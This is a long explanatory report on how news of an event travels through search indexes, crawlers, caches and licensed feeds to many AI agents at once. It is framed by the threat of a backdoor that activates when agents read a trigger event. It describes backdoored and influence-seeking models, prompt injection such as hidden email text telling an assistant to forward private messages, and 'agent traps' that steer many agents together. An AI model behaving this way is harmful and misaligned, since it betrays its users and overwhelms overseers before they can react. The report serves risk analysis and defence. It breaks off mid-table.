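# How breaking news reaches many AI agents at once through web search, retrieval and news feeds

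## The question and the path from an event to an agent

A language model learns about the world from text its developer collected up to some date. News of later events can reach it only while it is running, through a search tool, a news feed, a user or another program. When many copies of a model run at once with access to the web, a single piece of breaking news can reach many of them quickly. How many it reaches, and how quickly, depends on factors such as search indexes, stored copies of pages and when programs check for updates.

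### Agents, cutoffs and backdoors

An agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal with tools such as search, a browser or a code runner. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, similarly distinguishes agents, which take actions such as running code or using websites, from chatbots, which only answer questions. An agent that reads news can therefore act on it, sometimes before any person has looked at what it read.

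A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has no training data. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for a model released in September 2026, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, four months before the release. Cutoffs differ between models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test built from human-written puzzles, covered nine models. Six had stated cutoffs of 30 April 2026 or earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7 had cutoffs in June. An event in mid-May 2026 would therefore be missing from the training data of the first six, but might be included in that of the other three.

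A model's cutoff is also imprecise. Anthropic's *Models overview* separated the range of dates that the training data covers from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For one model, the data ran to January 2026 but the reliable knowledge only to August 2025. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared developers' stated dates with the dates models gave for themselves and the dates suggested by a test of their knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's date was January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the test put the latest boundary at December 2024. For one DeepSeek model, the model's own answer and the test result were ten months apart. A model can therefore mistake information that was in its training data for something new.

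Models usually get information from after the cutoff through web search. The model writes a query, a search system returns results, and their text enters the model's context, the text available to it when it produces its next step. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, lists three actions: running a search, opening a page and finding a passage within a page. On OpenAI's current interface, the model may or may not search, depending on the request, while an older family of search models always searches before answering. OpenAI expects that a model with search switched on will typically use it when a request concerns something after the cutoff. A model that does not search may lack information about recent events and answer wrongly about them, as Anthropic warns users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*.

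A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only when a certain input is present. The worry about news rests on the premise that training can make a model behave differently when it encounters news published after that training. The trigger event is the event whose report would set off the hidden behaviour. Exposure is the moment a report of it enters an agent's context, and activation is the start of the hidden behaviour, which may not follow exposure. If many deployed agents ran on a model with such a backdoor, how many would encounter a report of the trigger event, and how close together in time?

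### Why failures at the same time are worse

When one agent misbehaves, its operator can stop it, read the logs and warn others, who can withdraw the same model before their own copies misbehave. This works if failures come one after another. Suppose operators need six hours to notice a problem, agree on the cause and withdraw the model. If activations are spread evenly over six weeks, fewer than one agent in a hundred has activated by then, but if they all occur within six minutes, every agent has.

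Correlation between failures matters even when the average number of failures stays the same. If a thousand agents each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day and fail independently, operators see about ten failures a day, and more than 25 in a day less than once in a century. If the agents instead all fail together, with the same daily chance, most days have no failures, but about three or four times a year all thousand fail. A team staffed for ten failures a day can easily handle the first case but not the second. Dung and Mai similarly argue that the protection gained from layering several AI safety techniques depends on how correlated their failures are.

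The best-known account of the worry about joint failure is *What failure looks like*, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in 2019, well before agents with web search were common. He described two ways in which AI could go badly without one machine suddenly seizing power. In the first, society becomes ever better at pursuing what it can measure and drifts away from what people want. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence. Training searches over many possible behaviours and keeps those that score well, and a system that sought influence for its own ends would score well because good performance is a way to gain influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would come across such systems by default, though he did not claim to know how often.

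In his account, these systems do useful work while they are weak, and people correct the occasional bad failure. But if people catch the small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, which might persuade them to make a deeper fix. Meanwhile they rely more and more on automated systems, until society could no longer recover from what he called a "correlated automation failure". He expected an unrecoverable one to begin in a time of strain, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong in response to a local shock. Their failure would enlarge the disturbance and push other systems further from the conditions they were trained in, causing those to fail too.

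In Christiano's cascade, each failure helps cause the next, so the speed depends on how tightly the systems depend on one another. A backdoor that responds to news would produce the same result more directly, because agents that share a trigger need only read the same news and don't have to affect one another.

Christiano conceded that any precise picture of catastrophe is very unlikely to be right, and he did not offer his story as a forecast. In the first reply to the post, Wei Dai doubted that a single story could cover most of the risk and listed several others. Carl Shulman's objection bears more directly on agents and news. He thought the wording obscured the role of force in such scenarios, where people cannot take control back because AI systems have ended up controlling military power. A thousand agents that activate in the same minute do little harm if they can only draft emails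 for someone to approve, so the risk depends on what agents can do as well as when they act.

### Traps for many agents at once

In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind added the open web to the discussion. They use "trap" for content that someone places in a web page or other digital resource to mislead or exploit a visiting agent, and they sort traps by the part of the agent's operation they attack.

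| Class of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in a page's code that human visitors never see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording that tilts a summary |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Invented statements in a collection that the agent consults for facts |
| Behavioural control | Action | Text that leads an agent to send private data to an outsider |
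| Systemic | The joint behaviour of many agents | A headline that makes financial agents sell at the same time |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A stream of output that tires a reviewer into approving it |

The systemic class is closest to a trigger event. Franklin and colleagues reason that agents with similar training data, goals or underlying models are likely to react alike to the same signal, and that a reaction that is harmless in one agent may be ruinous when the whole population shares it. They distinguish this case, in which all agents respond to one signal, from cascades, in which agents respond to each other's actions, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010. They also borrow from game theory the idea of a correlation device, a public signal that separate parties base their actions on, which lets them coordinate without communicating. A trigger event would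 be such a device, and every copy of the model would already contain the rule for responding to it.

There is little evidence for this class of trap. Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. In the paper itself, he and his co-authors more cautiously describe systemic traps as a more theoretical danger, which they expect to emerge as agents become numerous. They also note that many kinds of trap have no standard benchmark. They cite a result by Gu and colleagues in which a doctored image in one agent's memory spreads through pairwise contact until almost every agent in a large group misbehaves. This result shows contagion between agents but doesn't measure how a population reacts to a report from outside.

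### An event, an instruction and a false report

A trigger event is easily confused with two other dangers, since all three reach an agent as text on a page.

Text hidden in a page that tells an agent to do something is usually called a prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email with concealed text that tells Claude to forward the user's private messages to an attacker. The attack can work without a backdoor if the model obeys text it should have treated as information. Developers have made quick progress against it. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5, and 1.0% against the larger Opus 5.5.

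A false report can mislead an agent without containing any command. An agent that believes the report does what would be sensible if it were true, such as selling shares or canceling a trip. The remedy is to check the claim against other sources, as careful human readers do.

When an event serves as the signal, the report of it may be accurate, the outlet may be reputable, and nobody need have written it with agents in mind. An ordinary model reads the report and carries on. The cause of the misbehaviour lies in the model, so the falling figures for prompt injection offer little reassurance. The defences that Franklin and colleagues suggest include filters that judge a source's credibility and scanners that look for hidden instructions, but an honest article in a respected newspaper would pass both. They also propose monitors that suspend an agent when its behaviour shifts. Those could still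 help, but only after the agent has activated, so it still matters how many agents activate before anyone reacts.

The three can overlap. Exposure depends on what an agent reads, so a convincing false report of a trigger event might set off the hidden behaviour even if the event never happened. A true report might not set it off if the model took the report for a hoax.

### Five steps from event to agent

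Between the event and any change in an agent's behaviour lie five steps.

1. Someone publishes the event. Until a news agency, a newspaper or an official body puts out a first report, a search has nothing to find.
2. The report enters an index or a feed. A search provider's software fetches the page and adds it to the provider's catalogue, after a delay known as the index lag, or the publisher sends the text straight to subscribers. Some searches draw on both routes: OpenAI also supplies its models with real-time feeds from third parties for sport, weather and finance.
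3. An agent looks. A user asks about the news, or a scheduled task comes round. An agent at work on somebody's spreadsheet may have no reason to look for days.
4. The search system serves the report, perhaps from a cache, a store of saved copies. OpenAI lets developers choose between live search, which is the default, and cached search, which never touches the live internet. AWS's *Web search*, Amazon's version for the OpenAI models that it hosts, works the other way round and by default answers from a stored snapshot of the web. A copy saved before the event cannot contain it. If the report does come through, this is the moment of exposure.
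5. The agent registers the report. The text is now in context, but the model may pass over it or refuse to believe it, and some chatbots denied outright in January 2026 that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The effect of a delay depends on the step where it occurs. If a search index takes ten minutes longer than usual to add the first report, every agent that relies on that index gets the news ten minutes later. This common delay leaves the gaps between their exposure times unchanged. The wait until an agent next has reason to look is a private delay, which varies between agents and so spreads their exposures out. The first two steps produce mostly common delays and the third mostly private ones. The fourth can produce either, depending on whether agents share a cache or each keep their own.

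No public experiment found so far follows a news event through all five steps in deployed agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) comes close in one respect, by documenting agents' exposure to adversarial instructions. The study analysed more than 228,000 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found such instructions in its mainstream communities, where agents encounter them during ordinary commenting and voting. It leaves to future research the conditions under which this material leads to coordinated behaviour. Other researchers have measured single steps, on different systems and often for unrelated purposes, so an estimate of how many agents would activate, and how close together in time, has to combine those measurements.

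## How a new report enters search indexes and licensed feeds

A news report passes through several stages before a search can return it. If an earthquake closes a large port, for example, a news agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press first sends its subscribers an alert, often a single line. Fuller text, called wire copy, follows as reporters learn more. Many newspapers and broadcasters post the same wire copy, and others write their own articles. A search provider's crawler, the program that fetches web pages, then has to find the article's address and download the page. Indexing software extracts the text and adds it to the index, the catalogue used to answer searches. Finally, a ranking system has to place the page high enough in the results for an agent to receive it.

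Journalists control the first part of the delay, from alert to article, and no public measurement found so far gives its usual length. The second part, from the article going online to its appearance in an index, is the index lag. Agents that use the same index share this lag, but agents that use different indexes may get the news at different times. The differences between providers' lags therefore matter more for clustering than their length.

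### How often a crawler looks

The web has trillions of pages, too many for a crawler to watch constantly, so it returns to each page at intervals to check for changes. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to unchanged pages.

The basic theory of revisiting pages comes from the early years of web search. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina define the freshness of a collection as the share of its stored copies that match the live pages at a given moment. They assume that a page changes at random times, independently of its earlier changes and at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). They report that data from 270 websites over more than four months fitted this assumption well.

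Let c be the average number of changes per minute and I the number of minutes between visits. Just after a visit, the stored copy is current. The probability that the page has not changed t minutes later is e^(−ct), so this is also the probability that the copy is still current. Averaging it over the whole interval, from t = 0 to t = I, gives

expected freshness = (1 − e^(−cI)) / (cI)

If a news front page changes every 30 minutes on average and a crawler visits it every 10 minutes, then c is 1/30 and cI is 1/3. Since e^(−1/3) is about 0.717, expected freshness is 0.283 divided by 0.333, or about 0.85. A search at a random moment has an 85% chance of finding a current copy. In the other 15% of cases, the copy has been out of date for about 3.4 minutes on average, according to Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for age.

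These figures are for evenly spaced visits. If the crawler made the same number of visits but chose a page at random each time, freshness would fall from 0.85 to 0.75.

Freshness describes pages that the crawler already knows. A news article usually has a new address, which the crawler finds through a link on a page it revisits, such as the front page. If the article goes up at a random moment between two evenly spaced visits, the wait is equally likely to be any length from zero to I and averages I/2. With visits every 10 minutes, the average wait is 5 minutes and the longest is 10. If visits were randomly timed with the same average gap, the average wait would double to I, because a new article is more likely to appear during a long gap than a short one.

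| Time between visits | Freshness of a page that changes every 30 minutes on average | Average wait to find a new link | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.97 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.85 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.63 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.43 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 12 hours | 1 day |

A crawler has many chances to find a major event because many outlets report it. If n outlets published at the same moment and the crawler visited each one every I minutes, at unrelated times, the expected wait until it found the first article would be I/(n + 1). For ten outlets and a 10-minute interval, that is about 55 seconds. Real outlets publish at different times, so the gain is smaller. Still, an agent needs only one report to learn of an event, and the first report of a big story can enter an index well before most of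 the others.

### Which pages a crawler watches

A crawler with limited capacity has to choose which pages to visit. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that visiting fast-changing pages most often is sometimes a mistake if the aim is average freshness. A copy of a page that changes every few seconds goes out of date almost at once, and the same visit might have kept the copy of a slower page current for a week.

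Average freshness is a poor aim for news, though, because interest in a story fades within days. Lefortier, Ostroumova and colleagues (2013), in *Timely crawling of high-quality ephemeral new content*, proposed a different measure at Yandex, the Russian search company. They valued a new page by the number of clicks it would still receive from search results after the crawler fetched it. That number falls roughly exponentially as the crawler's delay grows.

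To learn where short-lived pages appear, Lefortier and colleagues used Yandex's browser toolbar records to sample 50,000 new pages from a single week, each visited by at least one user. About 96% were short-lived, meaning that interest in them soon faded. Around 3,000 source pages were enough to reach 80% of the short-lived ones. Of these sources, 42% were the main pages of websites and 44% were category pages, such as a newspaper's politics section. A crawler can therefore find most news by frequently checking a fairly small number of main and category pages.

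They then fetched about 3,000 source pages from 100 popular Russian news sites and 50 blogs every 10 minutes for three weeks, and found about 415,000 new pages. They used this record to simulate crawlers with much less capacity. At one fetch every ten seconds, a crawler that prioritized sources with many expected clicks received 0.69 clicks per second, close to the 0.72 it would have received with unlimited capacity. A crawler that went through the sources in a fixed order received 0.46. The first crawler did better partly because it almost never revisited 70% of the sources.

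An efficient crawler thus produces very unequal lags. A report on a national newspaper's front page may enter the index within minutes, while the same facts on a small town's website may take days. The 10-minute interval was chosen for the 2013 experiment and is weak evidence of how often search engines visit news sites now. *Real-Time Web Search API* (2026), a guide from the search company You.com, gives the examples of a major news site revisited every few minutes and a niche blog revisited weekly, but does not present them as measurements.

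### Sitemaps and push notices

Publishers can help crawlers find new articles by providing a news sitemap, a file on their site that lists recent articles with their titles and publication times. Under the rules in Google's *News sitemaps*, the file should cover only the last two days and may list up to 1,000 articles. Google says these files help it discover articles faster, since the crawler can read one list instead of following links around the site. But Google News fetches the file only as often as it crawls the rest of the site, so a new article still has to wait for the crawler's next visit.

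Sitemaps can also signal that an existing page has changed, but these signals can be unreliable. Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked them on a public dataset of 18.5 million web addresses from Microsoft's Bing. On the pages that earlier researchers had assumed to have perfect signals, a real change followed fewer than 20% of the signals, and fewer than half of the changes came with a signal. Signals were better across the wider set of pages in the study, but very few pages scored above 80% on both measures. The signals are unreliable partly because people disagree about what counts as a change. For example, a publisher's software may send a signal for a corrected typo that a search engine would ignore.

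In their model, each signal multiplies the estimated chance that the stored copy is current by the share of signals that are false. If 80% are false, one signal lowers that chance by only a fifth, and three lower it by about half. It can therefore be reasonable for a busy crawler to delay refetching a page even after a signal. A new address in a news sitemap is harder to misread, so this reason for delay applies less to a first report than to later updates.

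A news site can notify search engines of a new article instead of waiting for their scheduled visits. Microsoft developed the IndexNow protocol for this with Yandex and the Czech search company Seznam.cz. When an editor publishes an article, the site's software sends the article's address to one participating search engine, along with a key that proves the sender controls the site. According to IndexNow's *FAQ*, the participating engines are Bing, Yandex, Seznam.cz, Naver, Yep and Amazon, and a notice to one reaches all of them. IndexNow's *Documentation for search engines* requires participants to share addresses "in a timely manner" but sets no specific time limit. Google does not take part, according to Website Spec's *IndexNow* in May 2026.

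Each engine still decides whether and when to fetch the page. In *Take control of your SEO game with real-time indexing*, Microsoft Bing says that search engines will generally crawl submitted addresses before other known addresses, but it doesn't guarantee indexing.

The protocol has nevertheless become a major route into Bing. *IndexNow*, a set of slides by Microsoft product manager Krishna Madhavan for an internet standards meeting, reports that half of the newly indexed pages people click in Bing's results come through it. Cloudflare's *Crawler Hints supports Microsoft’s IndexNow in helping users find new content* cites an earlier Microsoft figure of about 7%. Both figures come from Microsoft, which promotes the protocol, and they describe how pages arrive but not how fast.

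Push notices also affect how close together in time agents see an article. Without them, Bing and Yandex would each find it on their own schedules. A shared notice reaches both at nearly the same moment, which removes one source of timing differences between agents that rely on different engines.

### From the index to the results

An indexed page reaches an agent only if it ranks well for the agent's query. According to Madhavan's slides, Bing's ranking favours fresh content over old but does not favour pages submitted through IndexNow. The age of the pages cited also depends heavily on the query. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that when Chinese AI search products answered highly time-sensitive questions, 61% of the cited pages with a known date were less than about a month old, compared with 32% across all questions.

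A question only loosely related to an event may bring back pages from before it. *How Fast Does AI Learn?* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, put the same questions about the skier Lindsey Vonn to seven AI products before and after her crash in January 2026. Even products that had information about the crash tended to answer a question about recovery after knee surgery with information about her older operation. Agents that use the same index can therefore differ in whether they see a report, depending on what they ask, long after it has become available to all of them.

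Some tools fetch pages at the moment of the request. A tool that already has the address of a newspaper's front page can retrieve a headline that no index holds yet. But a search still can't find an article whose address is missing from the index. You.com's guide recommends searching the index first and then fetching the best few results live, which updates the text but doesn't shorten the delay in discovering new articles.

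### Measurements of the lag

No academic or first-party study found so far measures, in minutes or hours, how long an AI search product takes to index a new report. The best available evidence measures the delay only in days.

The most direct test is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). The researchers published 27 articles, some about concepts they had made up, and queried ten AI search platforms every day for 15 days. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited the articles on an invented concept one day after publication. Citations in ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Wenxin built up more slowly, on days 3 to 5. Daily queries can't distinguish a lag of ten minutes from one of twenty hours. Nobody else was writing about the invented concepts, so crawlers had few ways to find the articles about them. The lag is probably much shorter for a major event, which appears on many front pages that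 crawlers check often.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, took the 100 top searches on Google Trends on 15 September 2025 and ran them through several search products the same day. They pooled the topics from all the answers and counted how many each product covered. A version of GPT-4o that always searches covered 72% on average, ordinary Google results 67%, and Gemini with Google search 66%. The index GPT-4o used can't have been far behind Google's, though some of the queries, such as one about the release date of an Apple operating system, could be answered from older pages.

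Seer Interactive's study of Vonn's crash comes closer to breaking news, but it is weak evidence, from an agency that advises companies on how to appear in AI answers. Seer collected 361 responses to 11 questions between 25 January and 6 February 2026 and scored them from 0 (no awareness of the crash) to 3 (a full and accurate account). On the day of the crash, Perplexity averaged 2.0, Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews 1.5 each, and Gemini 1.2. A day later, all four averaged between 2.6 and 2.9.

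Seer Interactive counts ChatGPT as a fifth product that caught up within 24 hours, but there is little evidence for this. The study includes only 19 ChatGPT responses, and those collected after the crash all come from one date. Claude and Meta AI stayed near zero all week. Seer attributes this to the tested versions lacking web access, so their scores are not evidence about a search index. Seer reports its results by date, so they can't be used to distinguish a lag of minutes from one of several hours.

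Companies with a commercial interest have made stronger claims. Notified's *What an Analysis of 8,000 Press Releases Reveals About AI Visibility* reports that releases on its GlobeNewswire service took "hours, not days" to appear as citations in ChatGPT and Claude. The sample is large, but Notified sells press release distribution and presents the result as proof of the releases' value. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Touts Its Index Freshness As A Win For Google AI* (2025) recounts that in June 2025 Google's Jeff Dean pointed to the freshness of Google's index as an advantage. He was replying to a post by Delip Rao, who claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic used indexes without real-time or even regular updates, and neither man gave a figure.

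Several larger studies measure the age of the pages that AI products cite, which is different from index lag, the time a new page takes to enter an index. A good explanation of how vaccines work may enter an index an hour after publication, and chatbots may still cite it five years later. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) found a median age of 5.1 months for Claude's citations and 8.0 months for ChatGPT's, among about 101,000 citations with usable dates. For *URL Freshness in LLM Responses* (2025), Bhan, the head of a search-marketing software company, collected 90,000 citations from products with search switched on. Most of the pages with a known date were less than 300 days old.

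It would be easy to measure directly how long a new page takes to appear in search results. You.com's guide describes a test in which someone puts a unique word on a new page that crawlers can reach, searches for the word every 15 minutes, and notes when the page first appears. The guide gives no results. A useful version would repeat the test across providers and across sites of different prominence, because the delay for a page on an unknown blog doesn't show how long a front-page story in a national newspaper would take.

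There is currently reasonably good evidence that products that search the web can find a widely covered event in less than a day. A lag of minutes is plausible for outlets that a crawler checks often, but that estimate comes from theory about how crawlers revisit pages, not from tests of the products. An obscure report could easily take several days to appear.

### Licensed feeds

A licence can let an AI company receive news without using a crawler. In January 2025 the Associated Press agreed to supply Google with a feed of real-time news for the Gemini app. Later that month Agence France-Presse agreed to give Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, access to its stories. Newspapers have long received agency news through such feeds. The agency's system sends each item to customers as soon as an editor releases it, so they don't have to discover its web address or wait for a scheduled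 crawl.

A licensed feed can also save the time newspapers take to write and publish. Suppose an agency sends an alert at 12:00 and the first newspaper article goes online at 12:04. A crawler that visits every 10 minutes would find the article at 12:09 on average, and indexing would add a little more time. A chatbot with the agency's feed could have the alert within seconds of its release. These times are invented for illustration, since no public figures have been found so far for how long an item takes to reach a chatbot after an agency releases it.

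A chatbot may not use every item it receives through a feed, because the software still has to select items for a given question, just as a search engine has to rank pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, which tested the tools on articles from 20 publishers, found that licensing deals did not ensure accurate citation. Some tools cited syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. This is a serious problem for the publisher but matters less for exposure, because an agent that reads a copy still gets the news.

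Licences and restrictions on crawling also affect which outlets a product can draw on. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the institute's audit of 12,600 chatbot responses to questions about current news. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini in none. HAI says differences in scraping policy and licensing almost certainly explain the gap, although Grok has no publicly known agreement with the BBC. A story that only the BBC carried could reach one product within minutes but reach others only after another outlet repeated it.

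The effect of feeds on clustering depends on which products have them. If one product has a feed and its rivals rely on crawlers, its agents can learn of an event first, widening the gap between them and rival agents. If all the large products take a feed from the same agency, differences between their crawlers no longer matter for that agency's stories, and their agents could all find the first alert at nearly the same time. Access may also vary among products that use the same company's models. The Associated Press deal was for the Gemini app, so an agent that another firm builds on a Gemini model may have only ordinary search.

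## Whether an assistant searches, and whether it accepts what it finds

An agent receives an indexed report only if something starts a search, and most chatbots don't search on every request. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, explains that live search uses a lot of computing power and makes the user wait, so companies rely on automated systems that use signals from the prompt and its context to determine when to search. The companies don't disclose how this routing works, but the Tow Center thinks it probably changes constantly and varies from product to product.

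### How often products search

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) put the same 1,000 user prompts to several chatbots. GPT searched the web for 140 of them and Claude for 825. The study also found that the share of prompts leading to a search has risen steadily over time and varies by topic, with travel prompts leading to a search more often than health prompts.

Products search much more consistently when a question clearly needs current information. *Look It Up* (2025) tested four models on 288 questions that they could not answer correctly without a search. GPT-5-mini searched for 87.5% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 91.0%, GPT-5 for 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 93.9%. The models answered the rest from memory.

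An agent asked about a news event will probably search for it. An agent working on a spreadsheet would learn of the event only if a headline appeared on a page it opened for another reason.

Routing also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two system prompts that developers had published. Anthropic gave Claude a cutoff and told it to say that it often can't know about later events and to direct people to the web search tool, which they had to switch on themselves. xAI told Grok that its knowledge is "continuously updated" with no strict cutoff, although the version in the study had a listed cutoff of November 2024. xAI's prompt also encouraged deep searches of the social network X. Google and OpenAI did not publish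 the prompts for the products in the study.

The products also differ in their training data, search indexes and tools, so Suzgun and colleagues don't claim that these instructions explain why some answer news questions better than others. The user's settings can matter more than any of this, because an agent can't learn of an event by searching if search is turned off.

### The Maduro test

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked four chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said that Maduro was still free. Perplexity also rejected the premise, saying that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and suggesting that claims to the contrary came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's Gemini answered correctly, according to Gary Marcus's *Why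 ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, heard about the test from WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, who asked him to explain the errors.

ChatGPT also denied the attack to other users for much of the day, according to *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a report in the Spanish regional newspaper Levante-EMV. Some users offered screenshots of the news as proof, but the chatbots dismissed them as fake or as rumours. The answers had changed about 24 hours later, whereas Marcus found ChatGPT's answer corrected a couple of hours after he heard from Barrett. Both accounts are informal, and both could be accurate if different users' requests were routed differently.

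WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model knows nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center instead attributed them to inconsistent decisions about when to search. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

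The Tow Center's explanation is the better one. No chatbot could have had training data about a raid that had happened a few hours earlier, so Claude and Gemini needed to search as much as ChatGPT and Perplexity did. The training cutoff therefore can't explain why two products succeeded and two failed.

Still, the test on 5 January doesn't prove that ChatGPT failed to search on 3 January. By 5 January far more had been written about the raid, and OpenAI might have changed how ChatGPT handled the topic. Marcus believed OpenAI had patched the problem on the first day, but his only evidence was that the answer had changed. ChatGPT might also have searched on 3 January and received poor results, or disregarded good ones. Accurate reports from reputable outlets were already online, so it seems more likely that ChatGPT didn't search, or that its search was poorly targeted, than that there was nothing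 to find.

Perplexity's failure may have had a different cause. A company spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that Perplexity devoted less computing power to the question and so may have answered from old data. If so, the reader got old news because the system misclassified a genuine request.

### How often a search finds the news

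Suzgun and colleagues ran a far larger test than the Maduro one, which involved one event and a handful of answers. Theirs was the same audit of 12,600 responses that showed how differently chatbots cite the BBC. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned each day's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, 2,100 in all. Each question had five options and was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a quotation or a place. Six models answered every question with their own web search switched on.

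Four of the six models scored above 90%, from 90.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in between. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. The multiple-choice format inflated these scores, however. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on one day in April without the answer options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

The researchers switched search off for the US and Canada questions to see how much it contributed. Accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Without search, Grok 4's wrong answers rose from about one to about 12 out of 25 questions a day.

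A model can therefore answer a question about an event correctly without having read about it. Random guessing would get 20% of five-option questions right, and a model can do much better by ruling out unlikely options and using what it already knows about the people and places involved.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model missed the event either. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 errors by cause, and retrieval faults accounted for 71.5% of them. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had found too little relevant material or none. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources said 10–12%, and models answered from the English ones.

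Of the two faults, only the first is likely to leave an agent unaware of an event. An agent that reads an earthquake report with the wrong death toll may fail a quiz about the toll, but it has still learned that there was an earthquake. The first fault accounted for 581 wrong answers, or 4.6% of all 12,600 responses, which is a rough estimate of how often a chatbot misses a story that someone asks about. Lucky guesses hide some misses, and the three models that sorted the errors agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of them.

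The test conditions were also favourable, since the questions were precise and included the date, and the BBC is a prominent source. Models did worse on local stories and on Hindi questions. Average accuracy on the Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. However, all six models came out in 2025, and newer ones may search better.

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) set harder questions, which required a model to combine several articles about the same event. Its main test had 200 questions about events in November and December 2025, each checked by a person. Thirteen models used the same search software and could make up to five searches and five page visits per question. Accuracy ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 84.5% for a version of DeepSeek V3.2. The models tested without internet access scored between 3.5% and 21.5%,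 and some of their correct answers were guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models inferred from the CIA's history of covert operations that it was responsible.

The same model could score very differently with different search software. GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' software and 90% with OpenAI's own search service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' software but only 40% with Anthropic's service. Zhang and colleagues could not control how many searches the companies' services made, and could only speculate about why the scores differed. But the results suggest that two agents with the same model, and therefore any backdoor in it, could differ greatly in how reliably they find a report.

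Some agents fail before they receive any results. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search or browsing requests in the wrong format in 44% of the samples, compared with 0.5% for the most reliable models.

When searches worked, models often relied on the list of results, which gave each page's title, address and a short extract. On average, GPT-4.1 made 1.7 searches per question but opened only 0.6 pages. An agent can therefore be exposed to news without opening an article, since a headline such as "Earthquake closes port" is enough to report the event.

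### Rejecting true reports and accepting false ones

A model may find a report and still not accept it. In 8.2% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues examined, the model had replaced the evidence it retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2%. Such cases were rare overall, at 123 of 12,600 responses, or about 1%. But most of the questions concerned details of the day's news, which a model has little reason to doubt. The capture of a president by a foreign army conflicts much more sharply with what a model learned in training, so models could reject reports of such an event far more often.

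A test by Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, suggests that this happened with Maduro's capture. A journalist put the same questions to four assistants. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture, but ChatGPT treated the news reports it drew on as speculative and rejected the premise. The article appeared on 5 January, the same day the Tow Center got a correct answer from ChatGPT. If the journalist's account is right, better routing would not have fixed every wrong answer, because ChatGPT already had the news in this case.

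Models also make the opposite mistake of accepting false claims. Suzgun and colleagues took real events from the BBC's US and Canada coverage and changed one fact in each question. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche but paired them with an option describing the nine people who had died. Four models each answered 100 such questions. A model could get a question right by rejecting the false premise or by finding the true facts despite it. The researchers separately recorded whether the model noticed the error.

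| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
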